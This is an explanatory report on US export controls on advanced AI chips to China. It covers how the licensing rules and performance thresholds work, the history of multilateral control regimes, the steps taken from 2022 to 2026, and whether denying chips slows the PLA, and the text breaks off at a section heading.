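# US semiconductor export controls aimed at military use: how they work and whether acting alone shifts influence to other states

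## What are these export controls, and what do chips have to do with military power?

US semiconductor export controls forbid companies to sell certain computer chips, and the machines that make them, to certain foreign buyers without a US government licence. China is the main target. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, has concentrated on AI chips, the processors that train and run large artificial-intelligence models. The stated purpose is largely military. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Commerce Department official who in October 2023 accused the Chinese government of trying to steer civilian computing, space and AI technology into supercomputers for programmes that join civilian and military work.

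It is hard to aim export controls at military use because AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. A bank or a hospital buys the same chips that a weapons laboratory would, and a chip that has trained a chatbot can later train a system that finds ships in satellite photographs. Officials can't tell from the hardware which use a buyer intends.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training the model (adjusting those numbers) and running it (using them to answer a question) both consist mainly of repeatedly multiplying grids of numbers. A conventional processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first sold for video games, has thousands of small cores that do the same simple arithmetic simultaneously. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been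 in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, attribute the GPU's dominance in AI to this match between hardware and task. In 2017 Nvidia added "tensor cores", circuits that do only grid arithmetic. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock. Each of the sixteen numbers in the result takes four multiply-and-add steps, so a tensor core performed 64 of these steps per tick.

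Even so, a single chip is far too slow to train a large model. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3.1 405B model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in a big cluster it might reach 40% of that. At that rate, the training would take one chip about 3,000 years and 16,000 chips about ten weeks. Llama 3.1 is old by now, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large models double every six to ten months.

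Running one copy of a model takes fewer chips than training it, but a company that serves millions of people runs many copies at once. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs eleven chips to fit in memory. This is why people debating policy count computing power, the total amount of calculation that someone owns or rents.

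The speed of a chip's memory matters as well as its size, because a processor sits idle when memory can't deliver numbers as fast as the processor can use them. The gap between processor and memory speed has been growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years at the precisions most relevant to AI, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Chip designers address this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. A government can therefore try to hold back another country's AI chips by restricting memory instead of processors.

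### Who makes them

No one country makes an AI chip from start to finish. The work has four main stages, with a handful of firms at each.

| Stage | What the firms do | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Draw up the circuits | Nvidia, AMD (United States) |
| Manufacture | Print the circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Memory | Make and stack high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) |
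| Equipment | Build the machines that chip factories use | ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan); Applied Materials (United States) |

American firms are strongest in chip design. AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, but not by enough to threaten its hold on the market. Nvidia owns no chip factories and depends on TSMC to manufacture its processors. Elsewhere in the supply chain, the critical firms are more often foreign. CSIS describes the Netherlands as having a virtual monopoly on the most critical production equipment, ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Japanese firms have a near or total monopoly on some other tools.

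In December 2026, ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging (the assembly of processor and memory into one unit) and memory were all lagging behind demand. Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026. This demand matters when estimating what the controls cost American firms, because a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in China probably has another buyer.

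### Licences and dual-use goods

An export licence is government permission for a particular sale or set of sales. The exporter applies to BIS, stating what the item is, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS then chairs a review with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The officials can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. For some goods and destinations, BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to agree. Under "case-by-case review", an applicant has a real chance of approval.

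*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists separate laws for weapons and dual-use goods. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department licenses defence articles such as missiles and fighter aircraft. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority over dual-use goods, which Congress defined as items with both civilian uses and "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". Whether a dual-use item is put to military use depends on the buyer and the purpose, and a government thousands of miles away is badly placed to check either.

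For a long time the US mostly let such goods through. Before the 2022 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 97.9% of US exports to China of technology on the control list, worth $22.1 billion, went without a licence. In October 2022, at least for the most powerful AI chips, BIS stopped relying on its ability to tell good buyers from bad ones and began to require a licence for any customer in China.

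### Acting alone and acting together

A unilateral control is a restriction that one country imposes without matching rules in the other countries that supply the same thing. Non-participants are states that have not adopted it, which may be allies that sell competing goods, third countries that buy from everyone, or the target itself.

The objection to unilateral controls is that if the target can buy the item elsewhere, it still gets the item and the restricting country's firms lose the sale. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, cautions that even an incomplete control can have some effect, because it shrinks the supply open to the target and so may raise the price. Casey also notes that the often repeated claim that unilateral controls cost more than multilateral ones rests on few studies. A review from 2000 gave only a wide range for the static losses from export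 controls, between 0.007% and 0.2% of US GDP.

In November 1949 the United States and its West European allies agreed to create the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to work together to keep strategic goods from the communist states. It eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members signed no treaty, but their delegates met in Paris and agreed on secret lists of goods, which each government then wrote into its own law. If a firm wanted to sell something on the embargo list, its government had to request an exception and every member had to consent. Grimmett (2006) points out in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* that in practice this gave each member a veto over the others' exports, and that the United States was the member most likely to use it.

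The arrangement gave each government some assurance that other members were not secretly making sales it had refused. It also caused friction. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, reported that the United States pressed for the strictest embargo but accounted for about half of all exceptions (500 of the 1,035 that CoCom approved in 1978). This was perhaps because American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers. The Europeans, who traded more with the East, wanted shorter lists. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958.

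The US at first kept its allies in line through leverage, the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something or offering to grant it. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped restricted goods to the Soviet bloc. The US never carried out the threat, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid. But CoCom lasted until 1994. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Europe and Japan still found it useful long after the aid had stopped mattering, which suggests that they had their own reasons to belong.

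Some countries stayed out then too. Sweden and Switzerland could supply some of the goods on CoCom's lists but did not join, to protect their neutrality. They cooperated informally and, in the Office's judgement, rather unpredictably. They wanted to avoid sales that would cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members but did not want to promise anything in writing.

After the Cold War ended, CoCom's members dissolved it on 31 March 1994 and joined Russia and other states in founding the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began operating in 1996. Its 42 members agree by consensus on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods. They do not direct the arrangement against any particular country, and each member decides alone whether to approve a sale. A member may sell what another has recently refused to sell, a practice known as undercutting. If the goods are sensitive dual-use items, the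 member that undercuts must notify the others, usually afterwards. The US proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but according to Grimmett, Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement could not realistically produce a chip embargo on China, because Russia is a member and, as the Arms Control Association notes, any single member can block a proposal. China is not a member. Members have trouble agreeing even on rules that target no particular country. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that in 2024 they reached no consensus on quantum computers, and individual governments adopted national controls. The US has instead worked with smaller groups of countries and imposed controls before others do. Casey observes that a unilateral control can also serve as a signal to encourage hesitant suppliers to follow. A few months after the US acted in October 2022,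 Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to similar restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

### The main steps since 2022

The policy has not moved in one direction. In outline, as of early December 2026:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the rules, which now also catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the 2022 limits.
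- December 2024: BIS extends the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment, and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign bodies that may not receive controlled items without a licence.
- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to sort the whole world into tiers and license AI chips accordingly.
- May 2025: after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
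- January 2026: BIS moves from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, if the exporter meets security and supply conditions. President Trump had announced the month before that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the US government 25% of the proceeds.
- November 2026: BIS requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

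The January 2026 step relaxed the controls, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) says. The November rule, in force since the 19th, tightens them. BIS wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule may still change, since public comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

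Arguments over these rules tend to mix two questions. The first is whether the controls slow a rival military, so that the PLA, China's armed forces, gets useful AI later, or gets less of it, than it would if American firms could sell freely. The second is who gains influence, in sales or in leverage, when only some states restrict exports. Answering one does not answer the other. The controls could delay the PLA by years and still give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a lasting customer base. They could also have very little effect on the PLA and hardly hurt Nvidia, which has more orders than it can fill.

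## Why would denying chips slow a rival's armed forces?

The military case for the controls is a chain of reasoning, roughly as follows:

1. Military advantage will increasingly depend on AI.
2. The best AI takes very large amounts of computing power.
3. China can't make enough advanced chips to supply that power itself.
4. Civilian technology in China reaches the PLA.
5. So if the United States denies advanced chips to the whole country, the PLA gets capable AI later, or gets less of it.

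### Testing the links

CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* notes that the United States and China agree that leadership in AI is critical to future military power. Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as moving from machinery to networks and data, and then to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other emerging technologies. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA treats information as the decisive element of war and plans to paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command systems. It wants AI to find weak points in those systems, merge data from many sensors and advise commanders, partly because it doubts the judgement of its own officers.

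That is good evidence of what the PLA wants, but Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say they cannot tell whether the PLA is getting it. They also warn that America's lead in AI models does not mean its military will use AI better than the PLA does. By the same reasoning, holding back Chinese models does not automatically make the PLA a worse army.

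The argument that military AI depends on computing power is strongest for large language models, because training one takes thousands of chips, and weaker for other military software. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, supports strict controls but concedes that several military uses of AI, particularly computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have also learned to do more with less computing power, using efficient models, better software and chips weak enough to be legal. These gains probably don't cancel the disadvantage, because an American lab can often adopt the same methods and apply them to more chips.

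Bresnick reports that China's Huawei will make only about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which amounts to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. That is a severe shortage for a country with several ambitious AI companies, but it might be plenty for its army.

China's government has for years promoted the flow of civilian technology to the PLA under a strategy called military-civil fusion. Deng Xiaoping's earlier version, from 1978, encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a pillar of defence policy so that the PLA can draw on the whole economy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found many firms with no declared state ownership among the PLA's AI suppliers, though they could not say whether the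 strategy was the reason. The reason hardly matters to the theory behind the controls, which requires only that civilian technology reach the PLA.

The conclusion also assumes that a national shortage would reach the PLA. A government short of chips can supply its army first. Bresnick cites reports that Chinese officials have told AI companies to run their models on Chinese chips, while they consider letting in Nvidia's H200s for "advanced AI research and development". So Beijing already steers scarce chips towards the uses it values most. If the PLA needs only a modest number, it could get all it needs while Chinese internet companies bear the whole shortage.

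### Two routes from a chip to the PLA

Whether that worry defeats the argument depends on how American chips help the PLA. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article, McFaul and Bresnick distinguish two routes. The PLA can acquire the chips and use them itself, or it can adopt a model that a civilian company trained on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models appear repeatedly in PLA purchase documents, trained its models on Nvidia hardware.

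One order from May 2025 involves both routes. A PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which it cannot legally buy without a US licence. It wanted them to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics (presumably, how objects appear to radar and heat sensors) using two existing civilian AI models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of the 100,000-chip cluster a leading company might use to train a model. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier Llama 3.1 example.

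| | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, at eight chips each | 2 | 12,500 |
| Time to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch | About 190 years | About 11 days |
| Copies of a 70-billion-parameter model held in memory | 8 | 50,000 |

The laboratory could never train a leading model on its sixteen chips, but it doesn't need to. Its two chosen models need 140 and 64 gigabytes, so one copy of each fits on three chips, and fifteen chips hold five copies of each. The laboratory could also adapt a model to its own data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so adapting a 70-billion-parameter model using a billion tokens of radar reports would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 18 hours on the sixteen chips.

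BIS treats quantities as small as 16 chips as negligible in at least one setting. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies only above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster give as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). US rules use TPP to rank chips, and calculate it by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 chips. Sixteen chips are about 2% of the threshold, and 100,000 chips are about 130 times the threshold.

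Customs services can't reliably stop two servers, but they have a much better chance of noticing 12,500, which also need a very large building and a power station's worth of electricity. Two servers are useful to the PLA mainly because someone else has already done the expensive work of training a model. So if the controls slow the PLA, they probably do so mostly by slowing Chinese civilian companies. Giving the PLA priority doesn't protect it from this, because it can't requisition a model that nobody has been able to train.

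The direct route could matter more if the PLA moved from experiments to using AI throughout its forces. Bresnick thinks a shortage of advanced hardware may constrain it at that scale, since merging sensor data and running language models across many units takes far more than sixteen chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputes that the PLA wants American chips, saying it "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons. McFaul and Bresnick reply that the PLA keeps asking for them, but admit that many of its documents require domestic technology and that public records do not show how many American chips it uses.

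### From blocking buyers to blocking a country

For years the United States tried to keep chips from the Chinese military while selling them to everyone else in China. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The direct sales ended, but Gregory Allen writes in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 CSIS essay, that the university went on to build world-leading supercomputers with the banned chips, which it obtained through shell companies. American firms had generally obeyed the rules, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, but the chips leaked through networks of resellers inside China.

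A blacklist of buyers has two weaknesses. First, a Chinese organisation can set up a new shell company in days or weeks, while an American agency takes much longer to identify it and add it to the list. Second, the controls themselves provide no way to check who is using a chip, or for what, after the sale, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

The other problem would remain even if enforcement were perfect. CSET observed in 2022 that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which can lawfully buy American chips because they are not military users. A ban on military buyers does not stop a civilian company from training a model on lawfully bought chips and then selling the PLA a service. This is the second route again, and only restricting the civilian company can close it.

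In Allen's summary, the Biden administration's reply to Beijing was that if China's policy is military-civil fusion, the only realistic way to keep American chips from its military is to stop selling them to China. CSET's researchers had drawn a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. They agreed that controls on particular buyers were probably insufficient and proposed controls based on chips' technical features, but they warned that a complete chip embargo would alienate regional partners and endanger the American industry. They also thought the technical controls would need allies' support to work.

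The October 2022 rule applied to all of China but only to chips above a performance limit, so that China could still buy processors for games consoles. Allen judged the rule "fundamentally unilateral", even though the United States had consulted allies beforehand.

The drawback of this approach is that it treats every Chinese hospital and car maker as a possible supplier to the PLA. That is a big assumption, defensible only if the second route really helps the PLA militarily.

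### "As large of a lead as possible"

The aim changed at about the same time. Under the older test, described in CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), officials refused an export if the item was designed or likely to be used for military purposes, or if the sale would impair America's ability to stay ahead in technologies with possible military uses. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered at a technology summit on 16 September, Sullivan said the old "sliding scale" had required the US to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS issued its new rules three weeks later. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

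The two policies diverge over time. If each generation of chips doubles performance and the US sells only chips that are two generations old, the buyer is always a factor of four behind. If the US instead fixes a performance limit and never raises it, the gap keeps growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's best chips doubled roughly every year and a half. At that pace, a buyer who starts level with the best chip and stays at the limit is a factor of four behind after three years and a factor of sixteen behind after six. According to Allen's CSIS essay, the Biden administration intended to hold the limit constant for this reason. The calculation compares single chips, though, and a buyer can make up part of the difference by using more of them or making better ones at home.

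Sullivan supported the new approach by saying that controls imposed after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that such controls could degrade an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time. Russia is a doubtful precedent for China, however. Russia was short of ordinary chips, and every major producer except China had joined the restrictions. China makes ordinary chips in large quantities, and the controls on AI chips do not cover them.

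The new aim also loosened the connection with military use. Officials seeking the largest possible lead in a foundational technology need not ask whether a military would ever use a particular chip. In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) consider the pursuit of technological supremacy fundamentally reasonable for US security, despite its drawbacks, and think voluntary cooperation among allies would be the best approach.

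The second Trump administration has partly abandoned the doctrine. BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, with conditions whose stated purpose was to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States in a way that would harm national security (Federal Register, 2026). A US lead of any size would satisfy the literal wording. The November rule did not restore Sullivan's standard.

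### Old chips and free models

Another objection, which is largely true, is that weapons don't run on the chips that the controls restrict. A missile that works today will still work without an H100. Allen notes that makers of aerospace and other safety-critical systems are reluctant to change designs that have already passed long tests, and keep using older chips.

Supporters of the controls can accept all of this, because their target is the data centres used to train and run large models away from the battlefield, for planning, intelligence analysis, weapons simulation and cyber operations. But the objection does limit what the controls could achieve. They can't disarm the PLA or degrade the missiles it already has, and it would be a mistake to judge them by that standard.

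A harder problem is that several Chinese companies release the weights of their models (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that export controls constrain the hardware China can build with but do not stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading around the world. A PLA unit can download a Chinese or American open-weight model without a contract, a licence or any contact with the company that trained it.

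Model weights are useless without chips to run them on, so a shortage still limits how many copies the PLA can use at once. But the sixteen-chip order shows that a useful number of copies doesn't take many chips. Someone also has to train each new model before anyone can publish it, so if Chinese companies train theirs later because they lack computing power, the PLA gets them later too.

The second reply is only partly right. Slowing Chinese companies hurts the PLA only to the extent that their models would have been better than the best ones published elsewhere. If an American firm gives away a model as good as DeepSeek's next one, delaying DeepSeek harms the PLA very little. Chip controls therefore do less for American security the more freely firms outside China publish their best models. Chinese companies can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs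 of a stronger one. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and others have done this with American models.

### What a delay is worth

No one can promise that export controls will keep AI from the PLA permanently. Bresnick calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time" and expects smuggling, Chinese-made chips and better software to weaken them. Their military value therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and what happens during it.

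When AI progresses faster, a given shortage of chips delays a rival by less time. Suppose that Chinese companies always have one-eighth of the computing power of American ones, and that the quality of a model depends only on the computing power behind it. One-eighth is a gap of three doublings. If the computing power behind the best models doubles every ten months, the Chinese companies are thirty months behind; if it doubles every four months, they are twelve months behind. The gap in computing power is eightfold in both cases, so each month of delay covers more progress when the doubling is faster.

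A short delay in a fast-moving field can therefore matter as much as a long one in a slow field, provided that armed forces can adopt new technology quickly enough. If the PLA takes five years to bring any new software into service, a twelve-month lag in models may make little difference next to the other causes of delay. But it seems to be trying to move much faster. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read specified delivery within three to six months, although these were mostly for small, experimental projects. The value of a delay also depends on how the Pentagon uses the time. Bresnick wants it to protect American forces against AI-enabled surveillance and to experiment with AI of its own. If it does neither, the delay only postpones the problem, which helps little unless a war would otherwise have come in the interval.

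The pace of AI progress also affects whether the benefits of the controls outweigh their main long-term drawback, which is that they may push China to build its own chip industry sooner. If AI brings its largest military changes within a few years, the United States benefits from the delay before that industry matures. If the changes take twenty years, China may have its own supply by then, and American companies will have lost the market. Bresnick thinks this drawback is small, because Beijing knows that any American permission could be withdrawn and would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. This is plausible for the Chinese government but less convincing for Chinese companies, which would often rather buy the better chip if they could.

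How much a lag in AI matters also depends on the task. Once the PLA has software that finds ships in satellite photographs well enough, being a year behind the best AI makes little difference to that job. In cyber operations, one side's AI attacks systems that the other side's AI defends, so no fixed level of ability is enough, and a lag of a few months could matter for as long as both sides keep improving. It could matter even more if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, since the side that is ahead would then tend to extend its lead.

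## How do the rules decide which chips may be sold, and to whom?

Whether an exporter needs a licence to sell a chip, and whether BIS will grant one, depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. These tests are in the Export Administration Regulations, BIS's rulebook for dual-use goods, which BIS has amended often. Under the rules as they stand in early December 2026, a German company can buy a thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips without a licence. A company in Beijing can apply for a licence with some chance of approval, but its subsidiary in Germany should expect a refusal.

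### Scoring the chip

Each item on the control list has a classification number. AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. To find out whether a chip belongs in 3A090, the exporter works out its total processing performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and b is the bit length of the operation. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. An H200 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of two, so the score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its score there is the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

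Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the figure used to calculate its TPP. The higher figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, which TPP ignores. If BIS counted sparsity, the H200 would score 31,664, far above the 21,000 limit for chips that BIS will now consider for sale to China.

### The 2022 test and the chips that got round it

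Under BIS's first test, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, so slow links limit a cluster's performance even when each chip is fast.

Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions, and the H100 met them easily. Nvidia then launched the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which were basically the same chips with slower links and needed no licence. The H800 was also worse at the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and wrote software to make up for the slow links.

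| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP per mm² | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

In October 2023 BIS replaced the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed, which, as CSET points out, was the very feature Nvidia had designed around. That alone was enough to catch the A800 and H800. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. There are now two classes of controlled processor:

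- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that BIS meant the first class to cover the most powerful data-centre chips and the second to cover weaker ones that could still train large AI models.

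The performance density limit is meant to stop a manufacturer from selling a powerful chip in pieces. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each quarter would score 3,958, which is under 4,800. But the density would still be 19.4, because the area shrinks along with the score, so each quarter would still need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the chip into ten to get each piece below 1,600, and the buyer would have to wire ten times as many chips together.

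The new test did not catch Nvidia's H20, which has a chip as large as the H100's but with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it just misses every threshold. Neither measure counts memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it rather good at running models, though it is poor at training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway. BIS can impose this requirement on one company's product without changing the published list.

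BIS treats gaming chips less strictly because they are less likely to end up in a data centre. For certain chips, the exporter can notify BIS of a sale and wait to see if it objects, which is faster than applying for a licence. A third class, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Memory already inside an AI chip does not fall under this class, and the exporter uses the processor's score to classify the chip.

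### Where the chip goes and who owns the buyer

BIS groups foreign countries by the risk it sees in them. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Group D:1 covers countries that raise general national-security concerns, and D:4, which includes the Gulf states, covers those that raise concerns about missile technology. The October 2022 chip controls applied only to China. A year later BIS extended them to all three groups, which made it harder to send chips to China through a third country.

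Since 17 November 2023, a buyer anywhere in the world has also needed a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad to continue training their models.

This requirement nearly disappeared by accident. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about 3A090.a chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the Diffusion Rule that May, exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone with it. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that BIS still enforced the requirement, because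 it predated the Diffusion Rule. Legitimate data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

BIS described this as a clarification, but it was probably an unpleasant surprise to any company that had sold H100s to a Chinese firm's Singapore office in the meantime.

### Named buyers and military users

Most of these tests apply to whole countries, but the Entity List names particular organisations. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who is on it. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. For most listed organisations, the licence requirement covers everything under the Export Administration Regulations, including goods that other buyers in China could get without a licence. BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption that it will deny them. Huawei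 has been on the list since 2019.

The restrictions used not to cover a listed company's subsidiary if it was legally separate and BIS had not listed it too. On 30 September 2025 BIS introduced the affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions to any company in which listed entities own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are counted together, so if one listed firm owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, selling to that company requires the same licences as selling to them. The exporter has to trace the ownership, which can be hard with a private Chinese firm.

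The rule was in force for less than six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, during a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule applies again.

Separate rules on military use long predate the AI chip controls. The regulations define a "military end user" as a country's armed services, national guard, national police or intelligence organisations, or anyone else whose activities are intended to support military end uses. "Military end use" means building something into a weapon or other military item, or helping to operate, maintain, develop or produce one. These rules require a licence for many ordinary goods, including chips too weak to be covered by 3A090, so an American company needs a licence to sell H20s to a PLA laboratory. A stricter rule on military intelligence covers every item subject to the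 regulations.

An exporter's duty depends on what it knows. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking, though an honest seller can still be deceived. The definition of a military end user also doesn't cover every civilian company that is useful to the PLA. If a PLA unit downloads an open model from Alibaba, Alibaba probably does not become a military end user, because it is unlikely to have intended to support a weapons programme.

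### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia's order for a thousand H200s would normally start at a TSMC factory in Taiwan. US law can reach foreign-made goods in two main ways. One applies when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the product's value, usually 25%.

The other is the foreign direct product rule, which covers even goods with no American parts. A foreign-made item falls under US control if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a version of this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) widened it along with the first AI chip controls. The version for AI chips applies only to items that meet both a product scope and a destination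 scope. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* made the destination scope worldwide. In practice, any chip factory outside China that can make an AI chip uses American equipment or design software, so the rule covers chips from nearly all of them.

Some sales that are subject to US rules don't need a licence. Suppose a South Korean company designs an AI chip and Samsung makes it in South Korea. The designer can sell the chip to a Japanese bank without a US licence, but needs one to sell it to a Chinese bank, even though no American is a party to the sale.

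So these controls are less unilateral in effect than they look. American law can bind foundries in South Korea and Taiwan without their governments' agreement, but the foundries comply because they depend on American machines, software and customers. A factory that needed none of these would have little reason to comply. Chinese factories also use American equipment, which legally puts many of Huawei's chips under the regulations. In May 2025, BIS warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US rules. BIS can put pressure on companies in Europe or the Gulf to heed that warning, but it has little power over companies in China.

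### January 2026: the H200 becomes negotiable

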